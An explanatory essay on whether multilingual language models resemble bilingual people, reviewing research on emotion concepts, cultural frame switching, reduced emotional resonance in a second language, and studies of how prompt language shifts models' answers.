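# Are multilingual language models like bilinguals? Emotion, cultural frame switching and judgment across languages

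## Bilinguals, multilingual models and how the two are compared

A bilingual is a person who uses two languages in everyday life. A multilingual language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text in many languages and can produce text in them. *Understanding bilingual memory* (French and Jacquet, 2004) traces serious psychological research on how one mind holds two languages to the early 1950s. The field has since turned to emotion as well. Many bilinguals report that their second language feels emotionally weaker than their first (reduced emotional resonance). Some show different emotional patterns when a language brings one of their cultures to mind (cultural frame switching), and some judge moral and risky choices differently in a foreign language (the foreign-language effect). Language models now answer questions in dozens of languages, and their answers can differ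 between languages. Whether this makes a model like a bilingual, particularly one with a separate set of emotion concepts for each language, depends largely on which bilinguals are meant and what the comparison claims.

### Kinds of bilingual

Researchers mostly use "bilingual" more loosely than people do in ordinary speech, where it means someone equally good at two languages, usually from birth. *Affective processing in bilingual speakers* (Pavlenko, 2012) counts anyone who uses two or more languages in daily life, whatever their skill in each. This covers people with very different histories, so the field needs finer terms. The L1 is a language learned from birth, and the L2 is one learned after early childhood. Simultaneous bilinguals learn both languages from birth, early bilinguals start the L2 before the age of 12, and late bilinguals start it after that. Some learn the L2 in a classroom,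 and others learn it in a country where most people speak it.

None of this determines which language comes more easily. A late Russian–German bilingual living in Germany may be more at ease in Russian overall but in German at work, while someone who grew up in the United States speaking Spanish at home may be more at ease in English, the L2. Even a modest knowledge of an L2 can affect how people use their L1, so a bilingual speaking the L1 is not equivalent to a monolingual. Pavlenko regards generalizing from one such population to all bilinguals as the most common error in the field.

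A bicultural is someone who has lived in two cultures and taken on both. Many bilinguals are not bicultural. For example, a Japanese student who learns English at school in Japan may read it well but have hardly met an English speaker. The difference matters for emotion because knowing the definition of an emotion word is not enough to use it as native speakers do. In a study described in *The Bilingual Mental Lexicon*, Pavlenko (2009) showed people films of scenes that a viewer might see as invasions of privacy or personal space. Russian has no ready word for either notion. Russian–English bilinguals living in the United States used these notions even when retelling the films in Russian, by borrowing or by literal translation ("he is invading her solitude"). Those who lived in Russia and had never visited an English-speaking country did not remark on how close the characters sat. Several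 could define *privacy* when asked but were unsure when to use the word.

Pavlenko and a colleague found a pattern similar to the one for privacy with an emotion verb, *perezhivat'*, which roughly means to suffer or worry keenly over something. Monolingual Russians regularly used it to describe the characters in two short films. American learners of Russian never did, although several recognised the word and said they had studied it. Russian–English bilinguals living in the United States did not use it either, which suggests that moving abroad can weaken the use of one emotion concept as well as build up another. *The role of language and cultural engagement in emotional fit with culture* (Zhou, Dewaele and colleagues, 2021) reports a related result on emotional fit, which is how closely a person's pattern of emotions matches the average pattern of a cultural group. Among 178 Chinese–English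 bilinguals, those with little exposure to English showed a drop in fit when they answered in English, and good-quality contact with Westerners made the drop smaller.

### Emotion concepts and language

The theory of constructed emotion offers one account of why language and upbringing could affect emotion this deeply. Its best-known proponent, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, explained in a 2017 interview with Nautilus that the brain uses concepts drawn from past experience to make sense of sensations, such as a racing heart or a tight stomach. It has no ready-made circuit for each emotion waiting to be triggered. If the brain applies the concept of anger, the person experiences anger. Anger can be loud in one person and cold and silent in another, so no single bodily or facial sign marks every case. Frye and Lindquist set out the hypothesis that concept knowledge binds such varied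 instances together, and they add that language is especially important for abstract categories of this kind. Children learn these concepts partly from talk. Gendron and Barrett (2018) describe how caregivers' words, often without any intention to teach, help a child learn which situations belong together. The theory has rivals. Basic-emotion theories hold that the primary emotional responses are innate and independent of language, and appraisal theories start from a person's evaluation of an event against their own goals and values.

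An emotion repertoire is the set of emotion concepts available to a speaker, with their typical causes, feelings and responses. The repertoire is *language-indexed* if the concepts that come readily to the speaker depend on the language in use. A constructionist would say that a bilingual with such a repertoire could have somewhat different emotions in each language. A basic-emotion theorist can also accept the definition, but would read the repertoire as a set of labels and judgments applied to emotions that everyone shares. A language-indexed repertoire need not consist of two monolingual ones, since bilinguals' emotion concepts may in some cases differ from those of monolinguals, as Pavlenko (2008) argues in *Emotion and emotion-laden words in the bilingual lexicon*.

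### Weinreich's three arrangements

In 1953, the linguist Uriel Weinreich introduced the field's terms for how a bilingual's two languages are related in the mind. De Groot and Barry (1992) summarise his three arrangements in *The multilingual community*. In a *coordinate* arrangement, a word and its translation have separate concepts. In a *compound* arrangement, they share a concept. In a *subordinative* arrangement, the second-language (L2) word connects to a concept only through the first-language (L1) word. Weinreich linked the subordinative arrangement with low proficiency, though he allowed that some people become fluent and still understand the L2 through the L1. He also held that one person may store different words in different ways, which many later researchers overlooked.

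Weinreich's example was English *book* and Russian *kniga*. Pavlenko objects that English and Russian speakers apply these words to the same objects, so the pair can only illustrate a shared concept. *Jealousy* is a better test. English speakers use the word for what a suspicious husband feels, what a child feels about a new baby brother, and what someone feels about a friend's holiday. Russian speakers use *revnost'* for lovers and siblings, but *zavist'* (envy) for the holiday.

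With a coordinate arrangement, Olga has an English concept of jealousy that covers the trip and a Russian concept of *revnost'* that does not. She says "I'm jealous" easily in English but would find *revnost'* absurd in the same situation. With a compound arrangement, she has one set of concepts for both languages. If that set keeps its Russian boundaries, she will say "envious" in English and avoid "jealous"; if years of English have erased the boundary between the two emotions, she may begin to treat them as one in Russian as well. With a subordinative arrangement, she understands "jealous" simply as a translation of *revnost'*. When an American friend says he is jealous of her holiday, she has to work out why he is using a word she associates with love affairs.

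Olga would speak almost the same English whether she were a compound bilingual whose concepts have Russian boundaries or a subordinative bilingual. The two types differ in how they get from a word to its concept, which might show in her reaction times but hardly in her choice of words.

Real speakers do not fit neatly under one heading either. In a 2006 study that Pavlenko reviews, Stepanova Sachs and Coley gave short stories about jealousy and envy to monolinguals and to Russian–English bilinguals who had learned English as teenagers or adults. When asked to name the emotion, Russian monolinguals kept the two words strictly apart, while English monolinguals accepted both *envy* and *jealousy* for the envy stories. The bilinguals followed the rule of whichever language the task was in, as a coordinate arrangement predicts. Participants then chose which two of three situations belonged together.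 When the three were an envy story, a jealousy story and a neutral one, Russian monolinguals treated all three as different. The bilinguals grouped envy with jealousy, as English monolinguals did, even though they had kept the two apart when naming them in Russian.

Much of the laboratory work on shared concepts relies on semantic priming, the finding that people recognise a word faster just after a related one. If a Hebrew word speeds up recognition of a related English word, the two languages presumably share a store of concepts. French and Jacquet report broad agreement, based on many such results, that a bilingual's languages share a conceptual level. But De Groot and Barry introduce two priming studies that reached opposite conclusions. Tzelgov and Eben-Ezra found priming between Hebrew and English even when people had too little time to form expectations, and concluded that concepts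 are shared. Keatley and de Gelder found that priming between Dutch and French disappeared when people had to answer before a deadline. They concluded that meanings are separate, but softened this conclusion because priming between direct translations survived the deadline.

Pavlenko's more basic objection is that reaction times measure how strongly two words are connected, and words can be strongly connected even if they refer to different sets of things. Experimenters have also tended to leave out words without a clear translation, which are the most likely to reveal a difference. For example, a bilingual may name a china cup and a drinking glass correctly in both English and Russian, but Russian groups paper cups with glasses. Pavlenko proposes asking which part of each concept the two languages share. This suits emotion words like *jealousy* better than a single judgment about the bilingual's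 whole mind.

### How a multilingual model is made

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word. The training program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them through a network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. At each position, the network gives a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Languages have very unequal shares of that text, usually with English far ahead, so a model gets much more training in some languages than in others.

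A neural network can learn to separate two languages without language labels. French and Jacquet describe an early demonstration, in which French built a network with two artificial languages of 12 words each, such as BOY, LIFTS and TOY in one and FEMME, SOULEVE and STYLO in the other. He trained it to predict the next word in 20,000 three-word sentences, with nothing in the input to mark the boundaries between sentences or languages. After training, the network's internal representations of the words formed a cluster for each language, with a cluster for each part of speech inside it, although the activity patterns for the two languages still overlapped heavily. A version with 1,536 words gave the same separation. The network had only the statistics of word order to learn from. Because it had no information about meaning, only grammatical role could make its representations of BOY and GARCON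 similar. A large model trained on real text, by contrast, has millions of passages in which a word and its translation appear in similar contexts.

After this first stage, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant through post-training. They train it on example conversations that show the kind of answer they want, and on ratings of which of two answers is better. Post-training shapes the assistant's tone, including how it talks about emotions. The post-training data may have a different mix of languages from the original text.

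After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but the language of the prompt can still change the model's output a great deal. Different tokens produce different activity inside the network, which leads to different probabilities for the next token. A Russian prompt can therefore bring out associations that were common in Russian text and rare in English text, but it cannot add a concept that training did not produce.

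A user can also mention a language instead of writing in it, for instance by telling the model to answer as a native speaker of Dutch. Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *From Monolingual to Bilingual*, combined the two methods. They asked two models whether words were positive or negative and scored the answers against ratings by English speakers. In the "monolingual" condition, they wrote the instructions in the language being tested and told the model that it spoke no other. In the "bilingual" condition, they wrote the instructions in English and described a speaker of both languages. Llama-3.3, whose training text was mainly English, agreed with the English ratings on 99% of words in English, 87% in Chinese and 56% in Dutch. Qwen2.5, which had both Dutch and Chinese in its training text, scored 21% in the monolingual Dutch condition and 67.5% in the bilingual one. The cause of that jump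 is unclear because the language of the instructions and the described speaker changed together. The scoring may also have contributed, since only exact matches counted. In Chinese, Qwen sometimes lost marks for an answer like "joyful" where the key had "positive".

### What the comparison can claim

Reasoning from bilinguals to models is an argument from analogy. It needs known similarities, an honest list of known differences, and some reason to think the similarities are relevant to the conclusion. For example, toxicologists test drugs on rats because rat and human livers break down many drugs by similar chemistry. A difference in the relevant enzyme would invalidate the inference from rats to humans, but an unrelated difference, such as rats having tails, does not.

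Bilinguals and multilingual models both handle several languages in a single system and use context to determine which one to produce, but the differences between them are large. A model learns mostly from text, though many now also take in images and sound. It has no bodily sensations to interpret, no parents and no experience of emigrating. Usually, no language came first in its training, because the training data mixes them in unequal amounts. How much these differences matter depends on what causes the human effect in question. If a language shifts a bicultural person's emotions through associations between words and situations, a model could learn many of those associations from text. If a second language feels emotionally weaker because its speaker learned it in a classroom rather than from a parent, that cause is absent in a model, and a similar pattern in its answers would need another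 explanation.

The comparison can also involve three separate claims. One is that a model's *outputs* change with the language of the prompt in the way that bilinguals' answers do. Researchers can test this by asking both the same questions, provided they control for translation and scoring.

A stronger claim, about *organisation*, is that a model stores its emotion concepts in something like one of Weinreich's arrangements. Answers alone cannot establish this because, as Olga's case shows, different arrangements can lead to the same words. Researchers can at least look inside a model. Yuan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Llama's internal activity to see whether they could detect a word's positive or negative tone. When such a classifier succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it to produce an answer.

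The strongest claim, about *felt emotion*, is that a model feels something, and feels it more in one language than in another. In humans, psychologists can compare what people report with bodily measures such as the electrical response of the skin. A model has no bodily responses to measure, and because it learned from text full of human reports of feeling, it would produce fluent reports of its own whether or not it felt anything. Findings about its internal organisation can't settle the question without a theory of what feeling requires. On Barrett's account, shame requires both a concept of shame and bodily sensations for that concept to interpret.

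## Three views of whether the comparison holds

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, gave a language model a scene, in English and in Japanese, in which someone receives an award in front of their coworkers. Psychological research on the two cultures suggests that an American should mostly feel proud, while a Japanese person should be more likely to feel embarrassed. Researchers disagree about what to expect from such a test. On the *switching view*, a Japanese prompt should bring out Japanese patterns, making "embarrassed" a more likely answer. On the *single-repertoire view*, the model has one set of emotion concepts, either shared by all its languages or mainly English, so it will express much the same pride in Japanese. On the *no-counterpart view*, the answer may change with the language, but it may change just as much with the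 wording of the question, and the psychology of bilinguals does not help predict how.

### The switching view

The switching view starts from the training text. Most people who write in Chinese grew up with Chinese norms, which affect what they write about families, quarrels and success. A model trained on Chinese text should learn some of these norms, and a Chinese prompt should bring them out. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) similarly argues that text in a culture's dominant language probably contains knowledge that is scarcer in other languages, and that a prompt in that language seems to trigger it. *Implicit bias in digital health* likens this to the language-of-interview effect in survey research, where people's answers depend partly on the language of the interview.

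*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) is the main source for this view. The researchers gave questions from cultural psychology to GPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, and report that answers in Chinese put more weight on relationships and context than answers in English. They attribute the difference to cultural patterns in the training text. Neither trait they measured is an emotion, so applying the finding to the award scene requires assuming that text also carries a culture's norms about feeling. This is plausible because people often write about their feelings, but a model could miss norms that people follow without stating them.

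*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) places Lu and colleagues' work in the "substitutive paradigm", in which researchers use models as stand-ins for human participants and assume that prompt language affects models as it affects bilinguals. But the abstract of Lu and colleagues' paper does not mention bilinguals. Interviewed for Dolan's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (2026), Lu and Zhang denied that AI "possesses" culture in the way humans do and again credited patterns in the text. The nearest thing to the comparison is in an MIT Sloan press release, *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), which calls an instruction to answer as a Chinese person "cultural priming", a term psychologists use for cues that bring a culture to a person's mind. In the terms of the previous section, Lu and colleagues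 make a claim about outputs, which could be true of a model that is otherwise nothing like a bilingual.

Other researchers do draw the parallel. Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, start from the "language-priming-culture hypothesis", the idea that using a language nudges bilinguals towards behaviour that suits the corresponding culture. They cite a study by Heller and colleagues in which Chinese–English bilinguals had more positive attitudes towards mental health issues when they read a scenario in English. Jia and colleagues extended the hypothesis to models, asking them how likely they would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to recommend a therapist to a friend who could not concentrate and had no energy. ChatGPT-4o averaged 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 70 and 46. The direction matches the human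 result, but it would also match if the models simply gave higher numbers in English, so a single scenario cannot establish that culture is the cause. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that a model's uneven ability across languages can also make its answers differ, but argues that the English–Chinese differences it found run in the direction that social context would explain.

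Results on factual questions also give the view some support. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to answer questions about a culture better in that culture's language than in English, even when their training text was mostly English. The exceptions were models such as Bloomz-7B, which were trained on little or no Persian and answered questions about Iranian culture better in English. However, knowing a fact about a culture is different from answering an emotional question as its members would.

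Even if the view is right, the mechanism differs from the human one. Zhang points out in the MIT Sloan release that many people speak English in Singapore and Malaysia, which are collectivist countries, while most English training text comes from individualist countries such as the United States. A bicultural person from Singapore may associate English with Singapore, because they have used it there. A model prompted in English would instead reflect the norms of the people who wrote most of its English training text.

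### The single-repertoire view

Havaldar and colleagues argue for this view in the case of emotion. Training on Wikipedia articles about the same topics in many languages makes a model's representations of those languages more similar. Some developers also train a model to give an English sentence and its translation the same internal representation. Havaldar and colleagues think this is harmful because emotion words rarely have exact translations. Where an English speaker would say "I feel frustrated", a Chinese speaker might well choose something other than the dictionary equivalent. A model that represents both phrases identically loses this difference, and since most of the training text is in English, the shared representation is likely to reflect the English concept. They compare GPT-4 answering in Japanese to an American who speaks fluent Japanese but knows nothing of Japanese culture.

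Supporters of the single-repertoire view can accept that models resemble bilinguals who are not bicultural, and still deny that models have an emotion repertoire for each language. Pavlenko's American learners of Russian, who knew *perezhivat'* but never used it, are a good example of such bilinguals.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly compares models that give English-centred answers in other languages to people whose native language influences how they speak a new one. But it also finds that models give more local answers when the prompt states the cultural context. Adding a pattern to a model's internal activity had a similar effect, and the same pattern worked for all the non-English languages in the study. If this holds for emotion too, Havaldar and colleagues overstate the damage, because the model still has the local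 knowledge and a change of language is not enough to bring it out.

Sources disagree about whether the single repertoire is English or belongs to no particular language. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, an article on the work of Lu and colleagues, claims that GPT and ERNIE process Chinese prompts directly in Chinese without translating. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, cite several studies as evidence that models reason in a shared, English-centred space before they produce words in a particular language. Both could be right, because a model can write a Chinese answer without first composing an English one and still rely on concepts that it learned mainly from English text. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) suggests that a model's languages may share concepts rather than English words, but its evidence comes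 from grammatical concepts, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, which are much easier to share across languages than jealousy or shame.

For emotion, *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) reports that two models predicted people's emotional responses best with English prompts, and that matching the prompt's language to the material's brought no reliable gain. It suggests that the models may use English as a "latent reasoning pivot", or that a matching language may amplify stereotypes about the culture and so lead the model to wrong predictions. Under the second explanation, the prompt language does bring out a culture-specific pattern, but a stereotyped one. A low score in a culture's own language is therefore weak evidence against frame switching, unless the researchers also look at the kind of mistakes the model makes.

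*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) looked at words like "this" and "that" rather than emotion. Chinese speakers switched easily between their own and another person's point of view when interpreting these words, while English speakers found this harder. The models behaved much the same way in both languages, more like the English speakers than the Chinese speakers.

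### The no-counterpart view

Hu and colleagues call their alternative "Machine Culture", meaning regularities in a model's output that result from its training and use. They state explicitly that it is not a psychological concept. They give it three characteristics. First, the output is a statistical synthesis of text, with no lived experience behind it. Second, a change of language shifts the probabilities of different answers, whereas a bilingual who changes language draws on a stable cultural framework. Third, training on many languages blends contradictory cultural tendencies. In the award scene, such a model might answer "proud" to one phrasing of the Japanese question and "embarrassed" to another, with no underlying Japanese pattern to explain either answer.

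Hu and colleagues also assign a large role to post-training, which they say gives models a relentlessly positive "service persona" that hides any cultural differences learned from the original text. When Jia and colleagues used Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 rated the friend's depression at exactly 40 out of 100 every time, which would also be odd in a group of people. But Hu and colleagues concede that cultural differences from the earlier training may persist inside the model. If so, an assistant's internal organisation could still have a counterpart in bilingual psychology even if its outputs had none.

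Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object to giving models human questionnaires. People taking a collectivism scale rate how far they agree with statements about themselves and their groups, and the score is meaningful because a person has a self-concept to consult. A model has no self, so on their account a high score reflects only which tokens were probable. Sun and Wang also list other possible causes of a difference between languages. Chinese text may contain more collectivist themes, the two languages break into tokens differently, and the training data may include published questionnaires. The first cause is hard to distinguish from what Lu and Zhang propose, so the disagreement is partly about whether to call such a pattern a cultural tendency.

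Sun and Wang also make a weaker argument. They note that a short instruction to play a Chinese person changes the model's answers, and infer that the model has no intrinsic tendency. But bicultural people also change their answers in response to a cue, which is how psychologists discovered cultural frame switching. It matters more whether the changes are coherent. If prompting in Chinese activates a cultural frame, it should shift answers to related questions in the same direction, and do so again when the experimenter rewords them.

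Both papers deny that models do this. Sun and Wang expect prompt language to make little difference, while Hu and colleagues expect differences that are sometimes large but conflict from task to task.

### How the views fit Weinreich's arrangements

The coordinate arrangement naturally fits the switching view, but switching does not require it. A coordinate model would have one concept of pride for English and another for its Japanese translation. A compound model could have a single concept of pride with both American and Japanese associations, and the prompt language could make one set of associations more active than the other. Its outputs could be the same as those of a coordinate model.

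The single-repertoire view fits the compound arrangement if the concepts are neutral between languages. If they are mainly English, the arrangement is still compound if the Japanese word connects directly to a concept with English boundaries, but subordinative if it reaches the concept only through the English word. The suggestion that models share concepts rather than English words favours the compound arrangement. *Multilingual Factor Analysis* (2019) presents a method for matching words across languages that is explicitly modelled on Weinreich's compound arrangement and treats translations as products of one hidden concept. The method assumes shared concepts, so its success cannot show that language models learn them.

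*Don't Trust ChatGPT when Your Question is not in English* (2023) treats it as an open question which of the three arrangements language models have. It associates compound bilingualism with learning two languages from birth and, like Weinreich, links the subordinate kind to weaker skill in the second language. A model's training mixes languages in unequal amounts. This suggests compound bilingualism for its main languages, where it resembles a child in a bilingual home, and subordinate bilingualism for languages it has seen little of, where it resembles a beginner in a classroom.

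In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models that differed only in their training text. The bilingual models learned English plus one of eight other languages. The researchers measured where 1,000 English concepts fell on 50 contrasts, such as red versus white, and found that the other language could change a model's English concepts, most of all in its middle layers. There would be no reason to expect this if each language had fully separate concepts, or if other languages borrowed a fixed set of English ones. The result looks more like a compound arrangement in which each language influences the shared concepts. The Russian–English bilinguals who grouped envy with jealousy may be a human parallel. However, these models had only 310 million weights, and the experiment tested concepts in general rather than emotions.

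The no-counterpart view has no place in this scheme, because all three arrangements assume a stable link between a word and a concept.

### What each view predicts

To tell the views apart, researchers need questions on which two cultures differ in opposite directions, such as which emotions people ideally want to feel. Americans tend to want excitement more than Chinese people do, and Chinese people tend to want calm more than Americans do. The switching view predicts a crossover, in which each language moves a model's answers toward its own culture and away from the other. The model should rate excitement higher in English and calm higher in Chinese. Higher ratings of excitement in English would not be enough, because a model that was more effusive about everything in English would also produce them.

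The foreign-language effect is harder to apply. The holders of the three views say little about it, so the predictions below extend their positions. People can be more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when the dilemma is in a foreign language. On the switching view, no language is foreign to a model, since each is native to its own part of the training text. If every other language depends on English concepts, those languages are all foreign in a sense, and their weaker connection to the concepts might shift judgments in the same direction in all of them.

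The papers differ in a similar way on whether one language is stronger. *Implicit bias in digital health* suggests that a model may have a "native language advantage" in the language that dominates its training. Hu and colleagues think that English prompts often bring out greater capability and longer answers, which is unrelated to the emotional effect of a person's first language.

| Question | Switching view | Single-repertoire view | No-counterpart view | Where two views agree |
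|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does prompt language affect emotional answers? | Crossover pattern | Much the same emotions in every language, often close to English-speaking norms | Little effect, or effects that conflict between tasks and models | The single-repertoire view and one version of the no-counterpart view both predict little effect |
| What do internal representations look like? | Separate concepts for each language, or shared concepts whose associations change with the language | The same concepts for all languages, possibly with English boundaries | A blend of cultures with no stable pattern for each language | The switching and single-repertoire views are both compatible with shared concepts |
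| Is there a foreign-language effect? | Judgments follow each language's culture, with no common shift outside English | No shift if all languages reach the concepts equally well; a common shift if the others depend on English | Any shift varies with the model and the wording | The switching and no-counterpart views both predict no common direction |
| Is one language stronger? | Each language is strongest for its own culture | English, or whichever language dominates training | Often English, because answers in it are longer and more capable | The single-repertoire and no-counterpart views both predict an advantage for English |

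## Why a second language often feels weaker

Whether a model could have an emotionally stronger language depends partly on what makes one language stronger for a person. Reduced emotional resonance can mean that an insult hurts less, or "I love you" feels weaker, in a second language (L2). It can also mean a weaker bodily response, which the speaker may not notice. Toivo (2020) points out in *Reduced emotional resonance in bilinguals' L2* that even fully proficient speakers may find their L2 distant or "fake", so poor command of the language can't be the whole explanation. Some researchers think the same weakening explains the foreign-language effect on moral and risky choices.

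### What bilinguals report

Over a century ago, Sigmund Freud and his followers noticed that some patients preferred a later language for obscene words and for subjects that made them anxious, such as sex. Later therapists found that returning to the first language could bring back painful memories. Pavlenko, whose 2012 review covers most of the earlier research, describes a more systematic test by Schwanberg (2010). Nineteen late Spanish–English bilinguals with post-traumatic stress disorder rated their symptoms and recounted a traumatic memory in both languages. Their ratings were higher in Spanish, whichever language was tested first. However, people tend to remember events more readily in the language in which they took place, so the result may reflect where the events happened as much as the language itself.

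The largest survey is the Bilingualism and Emotions Questionnaire, which Jean-Marc Dewaele and Pavlenko ran online from 2001 to 2003. Its final database has answers from 1,579 people with 75 first languages. On average, they rated their first language as the most emotional and each later language as less emotional than the one before. They also rated swearwords as stronger in their first language, and used it more often to swear and to express anger. Some switched to a language their partner hardly understood because it felt more natural. Slightly fewer than half thought that "I love you" had more weight in their first language.

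Their second language seemed more emotional to people who had learned it early, and to those who had learned it at least partly outside a classroom. This is an important clue to the cause, but the respondents were unusual. They chose to take part, 71% were women, 90% had a university degree, and 79% studied or worked in fields related to language.

Ratings can also reflect people's beliefs about a language. Respondents rated swearwords in their first language as more emotional than that language as a whole, but swearwords in later languages as less emotional than those languages as a whole. Pavlenko suggests that people judge swearwords by how the words feel, and whole languages partly by reputation. The language people choose to use isn't a reliable guide to which one feels stronger either, since some prefer the weaker one to stay calm or avoid guilt.

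Puntoni and colleagues (2009) asked 64 people in Belgium, where some grow up with French and others with Dutch, to rate advertising slogans in both languages. The participants knew both, and rated the slogans in their own first language as more emotional, whichever language that was. This suggests that the difference doesn't arise because one language is more expressive than the other.

### Skin conductance

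A threatening or personally relevant word can make a person sweat slightly. Sweat conducts electricity, so electrodes on the fingertips can pick up the change, usually between 1 and 1.5 seconds after the word appears. People can't easily fake this response, and it doesn't depend on how they interpret a rating scale.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Harris, Ayçiçeği and Gleason (2003) tested 32 people living in the United States who had grown up with Turkish and learned English after the age of 12. The participants heard or read words and phrases in both languages, including neutral words, taboo words and parents' reprimands such as "Shame on you!" Turkish produced stronger skin responses than English, especially when participants heard the words. The gap was largest for the reprimands, and several people said afterwards that they could hear Turkish relatives scolding them.

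Participants in the earlier experiment may have responded more strongly to Turkish because hearing it in an American laboratory was strange or made them homesick. Harris, who later published as Caldwell-Harris, repeated the experiment with Ayçiçeği-Dinn on 70 Turkish–English bilinguals in Turkey. They left out the taboo words and again found stronger responses to Turkish, with the largest gap for reprimands.

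It is harder to rule out a difference between Turkish and English upbringing. Reprimands have no special effect on people who speak only English, and Pavlenko suggests that scolding may be milder in English-speaking families. If so, the reprimands might produce a gap even in someone who had grown up with both languages. *Embodiment and Emotional Memory in First vs. Second Language* (Baumeister, Foroni and colleagues, 2017) controlled for this kind of difference by testing native speakers of both its languages, English and Spanish. It analysed data from 26 late bilinguals recruited in Southern California and nearby parts of Mexico. Participants sorted happy, angry and neutral words by whether they had to do with emotion, while the researchers recorded skin conductance and facial muscle activity. The results gave only "partial support" for weaker bodily responses in the L2. This is a fairer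 test than the Turkish one, but its result is less clear, and it used ordinary emotional words, which may have less effect than a parent's reprimand.

Skin conductance measures arousal but doesn't show which emotion a person feels. Pavlenko illustrates this with German Jews who fled to English-speaking countries. In interviews that Schmid (2002) analysed, some associated German with persecution, while others still treasured it as the language of their childhood. Two such people might sweat equally on hearing German, one from fear and the other from affection.

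Arousal can also come from the effort or anxiety of using an L2. In another experiment by Caldwell-Harris and Ayçiçeği-Dinn, 45 Turkish–English bilinguals read true and false statements aloud. They reported feeling the Turkish lies more strongly, but their skin responses were larger in English for both true and false statements. Caldwell-Harris's review, *Emotionality Differences Between a Native and Foreign Language*, describes a similar result from a mock-crime study, where skin responses in the foreign language were high whether or not the material was emotional, which suggests stress. In both studies, the size of the responses alone might suggest that the L2 was the more emotional language.

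It is therefore better to compare emotional with neutral material, or unpleasant with pleasant material, within each language. A Polish–English experiment on mood shows why. Forty-seven women watched pleasant and unpleasant animated films. Between films, they judged whether sentences made sense, 22 reading in Polish and 25 in English. Those reading Polish averaged 0.75 skin responses above baseline during the unpleasant films and 0.28 during the pleasant ones. Those reading English averaged 0.70 and 0.83, which was not a reliable difference.

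The researchers concluded that the women were less sensitive to changes of mood in English. But during both kinds of film, the English group responded about as often as the Polish group did during the unpleasant ones, and its individual responses were larger. This looks more like extra arousal from a difficult task than numbness, and the researchers suggest that effort or anxiety may have obscured the emotional response. The women also reported the same drop in mood after the unpleasant films in both languages. The experiment is therefore evidence that bodily arousal differed between the languages, but not that the women felt less bad in English.

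### Pupil size and reaction times

Pupils widen with both emotional arousal and mental effort. In a 2018 experiment by García-Palacios and colleagues, participants learned that one signal meant a possible electric shock while another was safe. The difference in pupil size between the two signals was smaller when participants did the task in a foreign language, but their pupils were larger overall, presumably because the task was harder. Other researchers have found that pupils widen less when people read emotional sentences in their second language.

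Toivo compared pupil size with skin conductance, reaction times and people's own ratings because the field has no agreed way to measure emotional resonance. She also warns against simply translating a word list and comparing responses to the two versions. A word and its translation can differ in length, in how common they are and in how strongly native speakers react to them. Unless researchers account for this, they can mistake a difference between the word lists for a difference between a first and a second language.

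Reaction times show how automatically a person takes in a word's emotional meaning. In an emotional Stroop task, people name a word's colour while trying to ignore the word itself, and taboo words usually slow them down. Eilola and Havelka (2011) gave this task in English to 32 native speakers and 31 Greek–English bilinguals who had started English at about the age of eight. Negative and taboo words slowed both groups by similar amounts, but raised skin conductance only in the native speakers. The bilinguals evidently recognised the words' negative meaning quickly enough for it to interfere with the task, but had little or no bodily reaction.

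Other tasks do show less interference in the L2. Colbeck and Bowers (2012) asked people to report a colour word from a rapidly displayed series of words. When a taboo word came shortly before it, native English speakers made errors 13.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for Chinese–English bilinguals. The gap remained (13.0% against 6.7%) among people who could define all the taboo words, so ignorance of the words was not the reason.

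### Brain responses

Electrodes on the scalp can show, to within a fraction of a second, when the brain starts to respond differently to emotional and neutral words. Opitz and Degner (2012) found that emotional words attracted extra attention in both languages of German–French and French–German bilinguals, but slightly later in the second language.

In *Brain potentials reveal reduced sensitivity to negative content during second language production*, Jończyk, Naranowicz and colleagues (2024) measured a later response called the N400, which peaks about 0.4 seconds after a word and reflects the effort of processing its meaning. They tested 26 Polish–English bilinguals who were taking an intensive English-only course at a Polish university and had never lived in an English-speaking country. The participants read negative and neutral words aloud or translated them. Negative words produced a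 larger N400 than neutral ones in Polish but not in English, which the researchers interpret as shallower processing of negative meanings in English. Difficulty with English alone should have made the N400 larger.

In a second experiment with 30 people, a sad or neutral emoji appeared before each word, and this difference between the languages disappeared. The researchers suggest that the emoji prepared people for the kind of word that was coming. Ordinary conversation has similar cues, such as the speaker's face and tone of voice, so people may not show the weaker response to isolated second-language words when they are in conversation.

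Brain scans are slower but show where activity changes. In *Reading fiction in a foreign language reduces the neural synchronization*, Davydova, Marin Marin and colleagues (2025) scanned Spanish speakers with intermediate or better English while they read short passages of fiction, and obtained usable scans from 23 of them. Some participants read in Spanish the passages that others read in English, so differences between the texts could not explain differences between the languages. Compared with neutral passages, fearful ones produced a stronger response in the left hippocampus in Spanish than in English. In English, activity in a region that combines word meanings was also less closely linked to activity in the amygdala, which responds to threats. The researchers found no significant difference between the languages for happy passages.

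The hippocampus is also important for memory, so its response doesn't measure fear directly. An earlier study by Hsu and colleagues (2015), on which Davydova and colleagues modelled their task, found the L1 advantage for happiness rather than fear. German–English bilinguals read passages from the Harry Potter books, and happy passages produced an extra response in the amygdala only in German. Davydova and colleagues mention the idea that people mostly use an L2 in pleasant situations, so only its negative words lack emotional force. That would fit their own result but not the earlier one.

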